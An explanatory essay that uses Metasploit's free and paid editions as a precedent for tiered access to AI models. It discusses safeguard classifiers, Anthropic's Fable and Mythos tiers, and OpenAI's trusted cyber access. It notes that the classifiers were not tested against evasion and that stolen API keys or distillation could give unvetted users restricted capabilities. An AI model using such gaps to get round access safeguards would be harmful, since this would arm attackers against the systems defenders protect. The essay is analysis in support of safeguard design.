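# Metasploit's free and paid editions as a model for tiered access to capable AI

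## Open-core software, Metasploit and tiered AI models

Metasploit is a toolkit for testing the security of computer systems by breaking into them. The American programmer H. D. Moore started it in 2003, and Rapid7, a security company in Boston, has owned it since 2009. The free edition, the Metasploit Framework, is open source, so anyone may read, change and share the code. The paid edition, Metasploit Pro, is a proprietary product that Rapid7 builds on the Framework. The software industry calls this arrangement open core.

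Some AI developers now divide access to their models in a way that looks similar. The public gets a capable model with safeguards that block dangerous requests, while vetted users get the same model, or a closely related one, with fewer safeguards. Cybersecurity is an obvious place to do this because the work is dual-use. The skill of finding a hole in a bank's network is useful to both the bank and someone trying to rob it. Metasploit is a natural precedent because it has made dual-use software publicly available for 23 years, and a company has also sold a fuller edition for the last 16.

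### Exploits, payloads and modules

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, authorised by its owner to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester looks for a vulnerability, which may be a bug in a program or, under the broad definition in Rapid7's *Glossary*, just a weak password. An exploit is a program that uses one particular vulnerability to gain access. A payload is the code that runs once the exploit has worked, and it determines what the tester can do next, such as typing commands on the machine or reading its files. Metasploit keeps exploits and payloads as modules, which are standalone pieces of code that plug into a common framework. Other modules scan networks or gather information after a break-in.

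The toolkit's main advantage is that it separates the exploit from the payload. Moore (2010), in *Metasploit and Money*, traced the idea to a small consulting firm where he worked in 2003, whose testers depended on scripts from public and half-underground sources. A typical public exploit had one obsolete payload built in and used fixed values that suited a single version of the target. It seldom included notes on how much room there was for a different payload. To adapt it, a tester had to set up a copy of the target and work out the flaw again. In Metasploit, exploit writers record those constraints in a standard form, and the framework can then fit in any payload that suits the target.

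Version 3.0, released in March 2007, had 177 exploits and 104 payloads, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 3.0 RELEASED!* (2007). If every payload had worked with every exploit, there would have been more than 18,000 combinations. The real number was lower, since a Windows payload is useless on a Linux machine, but a new exploit still works at once with every compatible payload that other people have already written. This saves an intruder as much work as it saves a professional tester, and the software cannot check whether the target's owner agreed to the attack.

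It still leaves some of the work to the user, though. In Rapid7's *Approaching Metasploit 3.4.0 and Metasploit Express* (2010), Moore described choosing the right modules, in the right order and with the right settings, as one of the hardest skills in the profession. Rapid7 later sold paid editions that made this easier.

### A hobby project and its licences

The first version came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits, and hardly anyone liked it. One person sent Moore a nasty email about the code's quality and then became the project's second developer, under the name spoonm. Version 2.0 followed in April 2004, and experienced exploit writers dismissed it as a toy for "script kiddies", people who run attack tools they do not understand. It attracted users and contributors anyway, and between 2005 and 2007 the developers rewrote all of it from the programming language Perl into Ruby.

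Over the same years, Metasploit's developers changed their minds about who could make money from it. Versions 1 and 2 came under two open-source licences, the GPL and the Perl Artistic License, which let anyone sell products containing the code, and some companies did. In *Metasploit 3.2 BSD Licensing* (2008), a post now on Rapid7's blog, Moore recalled a vendor that sold laptops with Metasploit 2 on them purely to demonstrate that its own product could detect it. Another company sold an exploit tool whose coverage appeared to match Metasploit's exploit for exploit. Both companies were within their rights, but the developers were annoyed that neither sent back a single patch or bug report.

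For version 3.0, Metasploit's developers moved their copyrights into a company, hired a lawyer and wrote their own licence. *Framework License* (Moore, 2006), a draft Moore posted to the project's mailing list, prohibited selling the software, putting any part of it into a commercial application or distributing modified copies. Testers could still charge clients for work they did with it. Users of versions 3.0 and 3.1 therefore paid nothing and could read the source, but the software was not open source in the usual sense.

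These terms protected Metasploit from competitors but did little about criminals. A paragraph in the draft required users to obey the law, but there was no way to check whether they did. Metasploit's restrictive period was therefore not an early attempt to limit misuse.

The period lasted less than two years. Two of the three core developers left in early 2008, and Moore needed new ones, but the existing licence would have given them little control over their own contributions. He moved the entire codebase to the BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change, rename and sell the code with almost no conditions. The toolkit as a whole had never used this licence before. Version 3.2 came out under it in November 2008 (*MetaSploit FrameWork 3.2 Released*, 2008). Moore expected companies to take advantage of the change but thought the project was by then strong enough to compete with people selling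 its own code.

### Rapid7 and the paid editions

Rapid7 announced on 21 October 2009 that it had bought Metasploit, including its copyrights, trademarks and internet domains. Moore joined as chief security officer and remained the toolkit's chief architect. Rapid7 already sold NeXpose, a vulnerability scanner that looks for known flaws without breaking in. Higgins (2009), in *Metasploit Project Sold To Rapid7*, reported that the company wanted exploits to show its customers which of those flaws an attacker could use. Rapid7's Corey Thomas also told Rubens (2009), in *Does Metasploit Have a Future?*, that some customers had refused to use Metasploit because it came without support and had a reputation as a hackers' tool.

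The paid editions followed quickly. In April 2010 Moore announced Metasploit Express, which combined the unmodified Framework with a graphical interface and a program to automate the steps of a test. It cost $3,000 per user per year, according to Help Net Security's launch report, *Metasploit Express*. Metasploit Pro arrived that October with further features for professional teams and cost $15,000, according to SecurityWeek. A year later Rapid7 added the Community edition, which was free but proprietary. Moore explained in SecurityWeek's *Rapid7 Launches Community Edition of Metasploit Pro* that it was for IT staff who wanted to check a vulnerability but were not comfortable with the command line.

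The free Framework grew alongside the commercial products. In its first year under Rapid7, it went from 445 exploits to 613. Moore, writing for Rapid7 (2010), said money from the commercial products had made many of the improvements possible or brought them forward. In Help Net Security's *Past, present and future of Metasploit*, he said about 120,000 internet addresses were fetching updates each month, up from 22,000 before the sale. These figures come from the owner, and internet addresses are only a rough measure of users, but they are still evidence against the fear, common in 2009, that the purchase would end the free edition.

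Rapid7 withdrew two of the four editions in 2019, leaving the Framework and Pro. It had given a year's notice that it would end Express in June 2019 to concentrate on Pro (Rapid7, 2018). On 18 July 2019 it also stopped offering Community, though existing users could carry on until their one-year licences ran out. Rapid7 explained in *End of Sale Announced for Metasploit Community* (2019) that Community had once been among the few easy ways to install Metasploit, but that popular security-oriented versions of Linux now included the toolkit.

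Community and the Framework were both free of charge, but Rapid7 could withdraw only Community. The Framework's BSD licence does not expire, so anyone with a copy could keep developing the software if Rapid7 stopped.

### Open core and two alternatives

In an open-core business, the basic software is open source and a company sells a proprietary edition built on it. Andrew Lampitt coined the term in August 2008. Lampitt (2009) said in *Open-Core Licensing* that he had only described what the more successful open-source vendors were already doing. The trade site Datamation applied the label to Metasploit Express as soon as Moore announced it.

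Before that, the usual advice was to follow Red Hat, which built its business on supporting Linux. Widenius, a co-founder of the database company MySQL, defines this services model as one in which a company gives the whole product away and earns its income from support, training and similar work. The company therefore holds no edition back. Lampitt objected that the number of people who have installed the product limits how much support a company can sell. Rapid7 ended up combining elements of both models, since customers of its paid editions also received partial support for the Framework.

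The other alternative is to close the source, as Metasploit's users had seen happen with Nessus, a free vulnerability scanner. Its creator, Renaud Deraison, counted 75,000 organisations using it. In October 2005 he announced that version 3 would be free of charge but no longer licensed under the GPL. His company, Tenable, had much the same complaint as Moore. *Nessus security tool closes its source* (LeMay, 2005) quotes Deraison as saying that rivals were "using the source code against us" by selling or renting out machines with Nessus inside. He added that virtually no outsider had improved the scanning engine in six years.

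Tenable promised to keep maintaining the open version 2. Fyodor, who wrote the network scanner Nmap, doubted in *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects* (2005) that this would last long. *Nessus 3.0 Closes the Book on Open Source* reports that some users did not wait and started a separate project from the open code, backed by a non-profit organisation. By 2009 commercial users of Nessus had to buy a subscription. Thomas told Rubens that Tenable had taken from its community and contributed nothing. He was speaking as a competitor, but Rapid7 had plainly studied the case.

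Bradley Kuhn, a free software campaigner, argued in *Does “Open Core” Actually Differ from Proprietary Relicensing?* (2010) that open core would end up in the same place, because companies with the exclusive power to sell a program under proprietary terms eventually abandon the harmless uses of that power. Sixteen years later, the Metasploit Framework is still under the BSD licence. One likely reason is that Rapid7 never had that exclusive power. Any competitor may sell a product based on the Framework, so if Rapid7 closed future versions, somebody else could continue developing the existing code, perhaps with its contributors.

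A company can also limit free use for a time instead of withholding features. Widenius proposed a licence under which some users pay for a fixed period, for which he suggested three years, before the same code automatically becomes open source. Moore promised Metasploit's users the opposite order, with new exploits going into the free Framework before the paid edition.

### The AI side of the comparison

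An AI model of the kind discussed here consists mainly of its weights, the numbers a developer produces by training it on large amounts of data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing certain requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer may still keep the training data and methods private, so "open-weight" implies less access than "open source". As with a BSD release, the developer cannot recall copies of the weights after publishing them.

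Developers of the most capable models mostly keep the weights private and run the model as a hosted service. This is a form of structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service without getting a copy of it. The developer can log customers' requests, change the rules quickly or close an account. Rapid7 has no such control over a copy of the Metasploit Framework on someone's laptop.

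Hosting also lets a developer put other software between the user and the model. A safeguard classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that reads requests and answers and estimates how likely they are to fall into a prohibited category, such as help with writing malicious software. If the estimate is high enough, the service blocks the answer or passes the request to a weaker model. Classifiers miss some prohibited requests and flag some legitimate ones. False alarms are a particular problem for penetration testers, because a request for an exploit looks much the same whether or not the target's owner has agreed to the test. Since the classifier is separate from the model, the developer can relax it for one account and leave it on for everyone else. The general tier is the version anyone can use, with its safeguards on. The restricted tier is the version, or the level of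 permission, open only to users the developer has vetted.

Even when a model's weights are secret, a developer can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. This takes a large number of answers, which a paying customer can collect. Moore met a cruder version of the problem with Metasploit 2. When he asked the company whose list of exploits looked suspiciously familiar, he learned that its programmers had written their own code, using Metasploit as a reference.

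Metasploit's free and paid editions resemble the general and restricted tiers of an AI model, but the two arrangements restrict different things. In 2010 all of Metasploit's editions shared the same exploits and payloads, and customers paid for convenience, teamwork and some advanced techniques. An AI developer restricts a tier because it thinks some of what the model can do is too dangerous for general use, and customers need the developer's approval as well as money.

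Despite this, Metasploit could still guide AI developers, but only if its free edition has helped defenders at least as much as attackers. Otherwise, its long survival shows only that people like free tools. The capabilities in a developer's restricted tier would also have to stay with the people it vetted, and rivals would have to take long enough to reproduce them for the head start (the time defenders have a capability before attackers get an equivalent) to be worth the trouble. Someone would also have to identify which applicants are defenders, accurately enough to keep attackers out without excluding the people the tier is for.

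## What Metasploit's paid edition held back

Reviewers usually describe Metasploit as a free core with paid automation, support and evasion (features that hide a test program from antivirus software and other defences). eSecurity Planet's *Metasploit Pen Testing*, for example, lists password guessing, complete reports and evasion among Pro's extras.

The description is right about support. It is half right about automation, because the free Framework could launch exploits automatically four years before Pro existed. Its claim about evasion has been out of date since 2018. Some of the confusion arose because Rapid7 used to offer two free editions, Framework and Community, and eSecurity Planet compared Pro with Community, which did lack evasion. The Framework matters more for a comparison with AI because Rapid7 cannot withdraw it.

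### The editions compared

The table below draws mainly on three Rapid7 documents: the sales page *Metasploit Pen Testing Tool*, the *Getting Started* documentation, and *Compare Product Editions*, an older feature chart that covers Community.

| Feature | Framework (free, open source) | Community (free, 2011–2019) | Pro (paid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manual use | Yes, by command line | Yes, in a web browser | Yes, either way |
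| Task chains | No, but users can write scripts | No | Yes |
| Automated password guessing | No, manual only | No | Yes |
| Phishing campaigns | No | No | Yes |
| Web interface | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports | No | No | Yes |
| Antivirus evasion | Since October 2018 | No | Yes |
| Support | Public forum and chat | Public forum | From Rapid7's staff |

A task chain runs a series of steps automatically. A phishing campaign uses fake emails and web pages to see which of an organisation's staff fall for them.

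The row for exploits is the most important. In a 2012 post, *Security Death Match*, Rapid7 defended open-source exploits against vendors who charged for theirs. It said that Community came with every exploit free of charge, while Pro "mostly adds features for productivity and reporting". Some reviewers still get this wrong. Comparitech credits Pro with "broader exploit libraries", although the same review's feature table lists the exploits for both editions.

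Eray Yilmaz, then Metasploit's new product manager, gave a similar account in *Being Product Manager of Metasploit* (Yilmaz, 2015). He saw two advantages in Pro. Its web interface made it easier to handle many targets at once, and it had extra features, some of them designed only to automate common tasks. He admitted that veteran testers still preferred the Framework.

Rapid7's documents leave some doubt about whether evasion is exclusive to Pro. The sales page lists payloads that evade leading antivirus products. However, *Getting Started* names six Pro features that the Framework lacks: task chains, social engineering (including phishing), vulnerability validation, the graphical interface, quick-start wizards and integration with Rapid7's scanner. It mentions evasion only in a longer list of everything Pro can do. This is weak evidence by itself, because the list of six also omits reports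 and automated password guessing, so Rapid7 probably did not mean it to be complete. The evasion modules that Rapid7 has since added to the Framework are much better evidence.

Some of Pro's features were more than conveniences. When it went on sale in 2010, SecurityWeek reported that it could clone websites for phishing tests and had more evasion features than the cheaper Express edition. It could also use a compromised machine to give the tester the same access as a computer plugged into the internal network. All of these features would help a real intruder. Rapid7 nevertheless sells Pro as an ordinary commercial product, with one exception. *Metasploit Pro Free Trial* describes an export-law review of requests from outside the United States and Canada.

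### How automation and evasion became free

Moore demonstrated automated exploitation in September 2006, in a post now on Rapid7's blog as *Metasploit 3.0 Automated Exploitation*. A single command matched the available exploits to the machines a user had scanned and launched every exploit that seemed to fit. Moore warned that the command treated every machine on the list as a target and that one way of matching exploits could cause a fair amount of collateral damage.

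Rapid7 removed the command from the Framework in late 2011, about a year after it began selling Pro. The company explained in *Six Ways to Automate Metasploit* (2011) that the code had "started off as a joke" and was more likely to crash than to produce anything useful. It acknowledged that the decision was controversial, and the removal also served Rapid7's commercial interests, since Pro had a better version. But a contributor maintained the old command as a free add-on, and Rapid7 left several other ways to automate the Framework. Users could write scripts and plugins, or control the software from another program through a documented interface. Pro had a similar interface that gave access to more features, and some customers used it to run exploits outside working hours or test passwords at dozens of sites at once.

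The free edition's automation improved considerably in January 2019 with version 5.0, the first major release since 2011. It let users run an exploit against many machines at once. Until then, Framework users had to write a script or repeat the work by hand. In *Metasploit Framework 5.0 Released!*, Rapid7 said users had long requested this feature. The release also added a second control interface, in a format that other programs commonly use. Rapid7 said the old interface was harder to test and to connect to other tools because it was unique to Metasploit. The company described the release as groundwork for "exploitation at scale".

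Evasion followed a similar path. Version 3.1 of the Framework, released in January 2008, already included a contributed feature that its author said defeated most analysis of a payload's code, according to Rapid7's release announcement (2008). Rapid7 nevertheless advertised antivirus evasion in its paid editions and left it out of Community. In October 2018, it added a module type for evasion to the Framework, along with the first examples and a technical paper. Version 5.0 added code libraries to help developers write more evasion modules.

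In *Introducing Metasploit's First Evasion Modules*, Rapid7 gave two reasons for adding them to the free Framework. The main one was that if the techniques were public, the wider security community could anticipate them and reduce their effect, and the company invited antivirus developers to take part. The other was that Framework users would no longer have to install external tools for evasion. Free users could therefore already get evasion elsewhere, and keeping it out of the Framework would have inconvenienced them without stopping many of them.

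Most recently, in 2026, Rapid7 added an interface to the free edition that lets AI models operate it. The first version, announced in May, could only look up information, such as which exploits were available and what a scan had found. By July, when the company published *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released*, the interface had 16 tools. Twelve only read information and are on by default. The other four can act on a target, for instance by running an exploit, and are off until the user turns them on.

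Rapid7 presents this default as a way to keep a person in charge of offensive actions. It may well prevent accidents, but it does not restrict access, because the person who might misuse the tools also controls the setting. An AI developer that hosts its model can keep the equivalent setting on its own servers. Version 6.5 also gave all users more evasion features.

### Armitage and other free substitutes

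Outsiders made some of these changes. The Framework's licence lets anyone build on the software, and they used it to make free versions of features that Pro customers paid for.

The best example is Armitage, a free graphical interface by the programmer Raphael Mudge. He announced it on 27 November 2010, about five weeks after Rapid7 launched Pro. In *ANN* (Raphael M, 2010), his message to the project's mailing list, he said he wanted to make Metasploit easier to use. Armitage drew a map of the machines on a network and suggested exploits for each, using the automated command that Rapid7 later removed. The Framework had already included a graphical interface in 2008, before there was a paid edition.

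Armitage soon had teamwork features as well. Rapid7 had advertised Pro as the world's first penetration-testing product with support for team collaboration. Less than a year later, Mudge (2011) described how several Armitage users could work through one copy of Metasploit, sharing an event log, data and access to the machines they had broken into. At first Metasploit stopped responding when more than five people connected, so he wrote a separate server that could handle ten or more. He tried the system at two student cyber-defence competitions and found shared access the most useful part. None of the features completely replaced the old ways of working together, but they let people specialise in the tasks they were good at.

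Rapid7 distributed Armitage with Metasploit, although it could have treated the tool as a competitor. In May 2012 it added Armitage's source code to the distribution so that developers could fix bugs more easily, according to its *Weekly Metasploit Update* (2012). Rapid7 probably supported Armitage because few of its users would have paid thousands of dollars for Pro, while a more usable Framework brought more people to Metasploit. Comparitech still recommends Armitage for making the free edition a better rival to the paid one.

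Automation was also available for free. In January 2018 a developer released AutoSploit, an open-source script that collects targets automatically and runs Metasploit against them (BlackBerry, 2018). The script needed no exploits of its own because it used the Framework's.

### What was harder to copy

A volunteer can write a graphical interface in a few months, but would find it much harder to keep testing thousands of modules and to provide phone support when one fails during a paid job. Mudge has not released a new version of his interface, Armitage, since August 2015.

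The paid editions financed Rapid7's expensive quality testing, but free users benefited from it too. By November 2010 Rapid7's staff were reviewing every contribution by hand and regularly checking that new code had not broken old features. Every week the company published a tested copy of the Framework, the same one it built the paid editions on (Rapid7, 2010). Free users could take that copy or a newer, less tested one.

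Integration with vulnerability scanners was only partly exclusive to Pro. Pro can check whether the flaws found by Rapid7's scanner are exploitable and use the results to prioritize fixes. The Framework could also connect to that scanner, and to two competing ones, through plugins, but Pro has the connection built in and keeps the results in one place.

Reports were probably the clearest example of a feature that businesses would pay for and hobbyists would not miss. Rapid7's older chart lists general summaries of a test, along with reports for the payment-card industry's security standard and for a US law on federal information security. A consultant has to give the client a document at the end of a job, and a company may have to show an auditor that it tested its systems, but an intruder has no use for such reports. Mudge seems to have found the same demand, since his later commercial product,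 Cobalt Strike, added report generation to Armitage's features.

Support is the one item that reviewers consistently get right. Metasploit's home page labels the Framework "Open Source" and Pro "Commercial Support". In the early days, the developers volunteered to take customers' first calls for help. Unlike software, which anyone can copy, this help was limited by the developers' time.

The current paid edition continues this pattern. *The Face of Penetration Testing is Changing*, from Rapid7, announced version 5.0 of Pro in March 2026. The release has a simpler workflow, an interactive map of the network, and suggested values for settings that users previously had to look up. Teams can label the machines they have access to, employees can sign in with their usual company account, and testers can repeat an attack with one click to check that a fix worked. One addition is more directly offensive.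 An expanded automated tool now finds and exploits nine common weaknesses in the system that issues digital certificates on many Windows networks, though most of the benefit is still that the tester has less to do by hand.

### Why a company gives exploits away

Rapid7 had other products to sell when it bought Metasploit. Help Net Security's *Open source penetration testing framework Metasploit acquired by Rapid7* quotes an open letter from its chief executive, Mike Tuchen, who wrote that the company would use the technology to improve NeXpose while putting more resources into the open-source Framework. Gray's *H D Moore sells Metasploit* reports that Rapid7 agreed to fund five full-time developers. It also quotes Moore's promise that "nothing that people are using today is going away", which was important to a project that depended on volunteers.

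Those volunteers supply much of what makes the paid product worth buying. Rapid7 said in 2012 that its community of 175,000 acted as "sensors" for new threats, because people sent in recordings of recent attacks, demonstrations of flaws and sometimes finished exploits. Members also tested other people's code. A company that charged for exploits would have to find or buy most of them itself, and keep doing so as software vendors fixed the flaws. Rapid7 still relies on these volunteers. In its *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up*, it said the year's modules would largely have been impossible without community members. The Framework gained 422 modules in the two years before version 6.5.

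The company also argued that free exploits were good for security. It said publication had pushed software vendors to issue patches they had delayed for months, and had lowered the price criminals could get for exploits on the black market. It dismissed the worry about arming attackers, saying they were usually a month to a year ahead and could afford the paid exploit packs anyway. This was marketing, and Rapid7 admitted that its contest between open-source and paid exploits might be rigged. But the post shows that Rapid7 had considered the danger of exploits and still chose to give them away.

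Usage grew quickly after the purchase. Moore counted more than 740,000 people who downloaded or updated the Framework in the first half of 2010, up 91 percent on the previous six months. He wrote for Rapid7 (2010) that the Framework gained 247 exploit modules and 184 modules for other tasks, such as scanning, in the nine months after the sale. On the first anniversary, Rapid7 reported in *Metasploit Anniversary Marks World's Most Successful Open Source Acquisition* that the number of users had grown more than fivefold and that developers had made more changes to the code in a year than in the previous three years combined. The fivefold figure covers a longer period than the 91 percent, and all these numbers again come from the owner.

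Very few of these people paid. By that first anniversary, just over 200 organisations were using Rapid7's commercial editions, or about one for every 3,700 people in Moore's count. Express had then been on sale for about five months and Pro for a day. If each organisation had bought one Express licence at the list price, Rapid7 would have earned about $600,000 a year from them, which might have paid for a small development team. So the business could work with a tiny share of paying users, as long as the free ones cost little to serve and some contributed code.

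Community followed a year later and fitted the same plan. Rapid7 explained in *Introducing Metasploit Community Edition!* that many of the IT staff Community was meant for were already using the Framework, often because their employers could not afford Pro. Community gave them a web interface, while Rapid7 kept the automation and reports to sell to larger companies.

A Pro subscription cost $12,600 per named user per year in July 2022, with no limit on machines or targets and no discount for five users. The best available source for these terms is a Rapid7 price list that South Carolina's procurement office published. Comparitech found resellers charging about $14,300 to $15,300. Pro launched at $15,000 in 2010, so its price has changed little in dollars and has fallen after inflation.

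The same list shows that Pro's customers were paying to save time. Rapid7 charged $2,915 a day for its own staff to run a penetration test, so a year of Pro cost about as much as four and a half days of an expert's time. A consultancy that saved a week of work per tester each year would come out ahead. For a hobbyist with free evenings, Pro made little financial sense.

### Price, danger and saved effort

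Metasploit's exploits, the part that gets an intruder into a machine, have always been free, while Rapid7 charges for compliance reports, which are harmless. If the company had divided the editions by danger, it would have restricted the exploits instead. It wrote openly in 2012 that Pro's extra features were for enterprises that could afford to pay.

The phishing tools and the deeper network access are partial exceptions, since they are dangerous and paid. But professional testers also have good reason to pay for them, so their place in Pro does not show that Rapid7 was trying to keep them from criminals. Rapid7 released evasion to everyone while leaving the compliance reports in Pro, which suggests that danger was not its reason for charging. If it had been, evasion should have been one of the last features to become free.

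One might reply that productivity is not so harmless, because saving effort is itself a capability. Automation lets a skilled person attack more targets and lets a less skilled person do things they otherwise couldn't. Moore thought choosing the right modules and settings was among the hardest parts of the job. *Make Metasploit Easy With Armitage* (Rubens, 2011) described a feature that automatically tried the most promising exploits and "requires very little skill". On this view, Rapid7 was selling something dangerous, even if it thought of it as convenience.

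The reply is correct, so "mainly productivity" should not reassure anyone. But it does not make Pro's price a safety measure. A rough form of automation was free from 2006, Armitage made it easier to use, and version 5.0 later let Framework users attack many machines at once. At most, the price kept the more polished tools from people with little money. It would not have stopped a successful criminal group, a point Rapid7 had made about its competitors' exploit packs.

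AI makes this problem harder to avoid. A capable model is useful to an intruder largely because it supplies skill and saves time, and a legitimate tester would pay for it for the same reasons. Rapid7 could publish the exploits and sell the labour-saving features separately. With AI, the capabilities that save labour may also be the dangerous ones for many tasks, so a developer could not sell one and withhold the other.

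## How AI developers divide access to capable models

AI developers divide access in other ways. Some give the public a weaker model, and some give away only the software around their model. Others let everyone use a capable model but decide what it will help with depending on the request and the customer.

### Four arrangements

AI developers come closest to open core when they publish the weights of one model and sell access to a stronger one. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that permits commercial use. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which it kept on its own servers.

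The match is imperfect, though. Metasploit Pro contains the Framework, so a volunteer's new exploit improves both editions, whereas GPT-5 is a separate model that doesn't benefit when a volunteer improves gpt-oss. The weaker model may also be too weak for the people who most need help. Google warned in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that smaller open-weight models might struggle to fix complex vulnerabilities and would leave security teams to build their own tools. Google was promoting its own hosted models at the time, but Rapid7 could not have made the same complaint about the Framework, which had every exploit that Pro had.

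A developer can also make its tools open source and keep the model closed. OpenAI's Codex command-line program, which writes and edits code, is open source. It runs on the programmer's own computer but normally relies on a model on OpenAI's servers to work out each step. An outsider can rewrite the program, much as Mudge gave Metasploit a new interface, but it is of little use without a model. This is nearly the reverse of open core, because the free part is an accessory rather than the main product.

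A developer can also run one model with two levels of safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The public and vetted customers use the same weights, but Anthropic blocks fewer requests from vetted customers.

Finally, a developer can train a separate version of a model for vetted users. Google DeepMind did this in July 2026 with 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of its general-purpose Flash model tuned to find and patch vulnerabilities. It planned to offer the model only to governments and trusted partners, through its code-repair tool CodeMender (Google DeepMind, 2026).

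People who cite Metasploit as a precedent for tiered AI usually have Anthropic's or OpenAI's vetted-access programmes in mind. In both, approved customers can use a hosted model but never receive its weights.

### One model under two names

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the same underlying model is available to anyone as Fable 5.2 and to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.2. Anthropic explained how it separates the two when it launched the first such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026.

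When a user sends a request to Fable, safeguard classifiers check whether it concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. If they flag nothing, Fable answers, and the user gets effectively the same performance as a Mythos customer. If they flag the request, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the service tells the user. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was much better for the user than a refusal.

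The cybersecurity classifiers check for exploits and for other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target or moving between machines inside a network. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive tasks in a mode that blocked flagged requests outright, and the model made no progress on any of the tasks. The test didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers, so it measures how much they cover but provides little evidence of how hard they are to fool.

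A vetted security organisation can use Mythos 5 for requests that the cyber safeguards would otherwise block, because Anthropic has lifted those safeguards for that customer. Anthropic planned a similar arrangement for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards left on. "Mythos" is therefore better understood as a set of permissions than as a separate product, since two organisations using it could have different requests blocked.

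This saves Anthropic from training a second model, but the model that everyone uses also has the dangerous capabilities, and only the safeguards block access to them. By contrast, Rapid7's free Framework does not contain Pro's proprietary features, so nobody can unlock them by bypassing a safeguard.

### From Project Glasswing to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first limited access to Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that protect important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

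Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so many participants probably paid little or nothing at first.

This was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic said it hoped to release the same capabilities to everyone once its safeguards were good enough, and in June it decided they were. It launched Fable 5 for the public and gave Glasswing members Mythos 5 as an upgrade. Both cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of the preview. Anthropic suspended access to both models that month and later restored it.

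In August, Anthropic let customers on its Enterprise plans use Mythos 5 indirectly, through a product that scans their code. It then released Mythos 5.1, again to a small group. In October, it merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, which had until then blocked fewer requests from vetted security professionals using the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Security teams could now apply for Mythos instead of waiting for an invitation.

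Anthropic released version 5.2 of both models on 9 November 2026. By the end of that month, it had opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector security teams on a version of Amazon's cloud for government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). In about seven months, access to Mythos had widened from roughly 50 organisations to a programme that accepted applications.

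### The Cyber Verification Program

The merged programme has three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), all three include the same models, which at launch were Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, with newer models to follow. The tiers differ in how much the classifiers let through.

Defense Access is for work such as monitoring a company's systems, responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and red teaming, in which testers imitate a real attacker to see how an organisation copes. Each higher tier has fewer cyber blocks but stricter identity checks and security controls, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the announcement. Anthropic is moving the former Glasswing members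 to Specialized Access, the highest tier, and reviews every new applicant for that tier with the US government. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

Applicants fill in one form, and Anthropic assigns each the highest tier they qualify for. The form asks for identity details, a description of the security work and a statement that the applicant has the required security controls in place. These controls include two that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires of Defense Access customers by 15 December 2026. Customers must adopt a form of login that a fake website cannot capture, and they must stop using API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect to a model. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. Anthropic probably restricts keys because anyone who steals a working one could use the restricted tier without being vetted.

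By default, customers must also let Anthropic store all their Mythos requests and answers for 30 days and monitor them for misuse. When Anthropic introduced this policy in June, it also applied it to Fable and promised not to train new models on the data. Some organisations already had an exemption from storage and can keep it for now. Anthropic is preparing a system that would keep the records on the customer's own infrastructure and run automated monitoring there.

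Under its terms, Anthropic "may review, narrow, or withdraw a grant" of access, and its ordinary usage policy still applies to everyone in the programme.

Approval covers work on the customer's own code, products and infrastructure, so a consultancy that wants to test its clients' systems needs separate permission for each service it offers. The consultancy's own staff must operate the model, and the client may see only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that customers would operate themselves, such as a vulnerability scanner built on Mythos. By contrast, even Metasploit's restrictive 2006 licence let testers charge clients for work done with the software. Much of the penetration-testing industry tests other people's systems, so this restriction affects the profession that Red Team Access is for.

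### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began vetting security users in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. TestingCatalog reported that it launched the programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant it had trained to refuse security work less often. Anthropic was then limiting Mythos Preview to invited organisations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

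OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three levels of access available by May. In its example, a user asked for a working exploit for a known flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, to check that a fix had worked. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declined and offered harmless alternatives, such as a program that checks which version of the software is installed. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

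GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined the next request, which was to run the exploit against a live internet address. The separately trained GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the attack and retrieved information from the target, a test server. In this example, the ordinary tier could help with defence, trusted access could produce an exploit, and the cyber model could use it on a running system.

At that point, OpenAI had trained the cyber model mainly to be more permissive, not to be much better at hacking, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. OpenAI released the full version in June as part of a wider security initiative called Daybreak.

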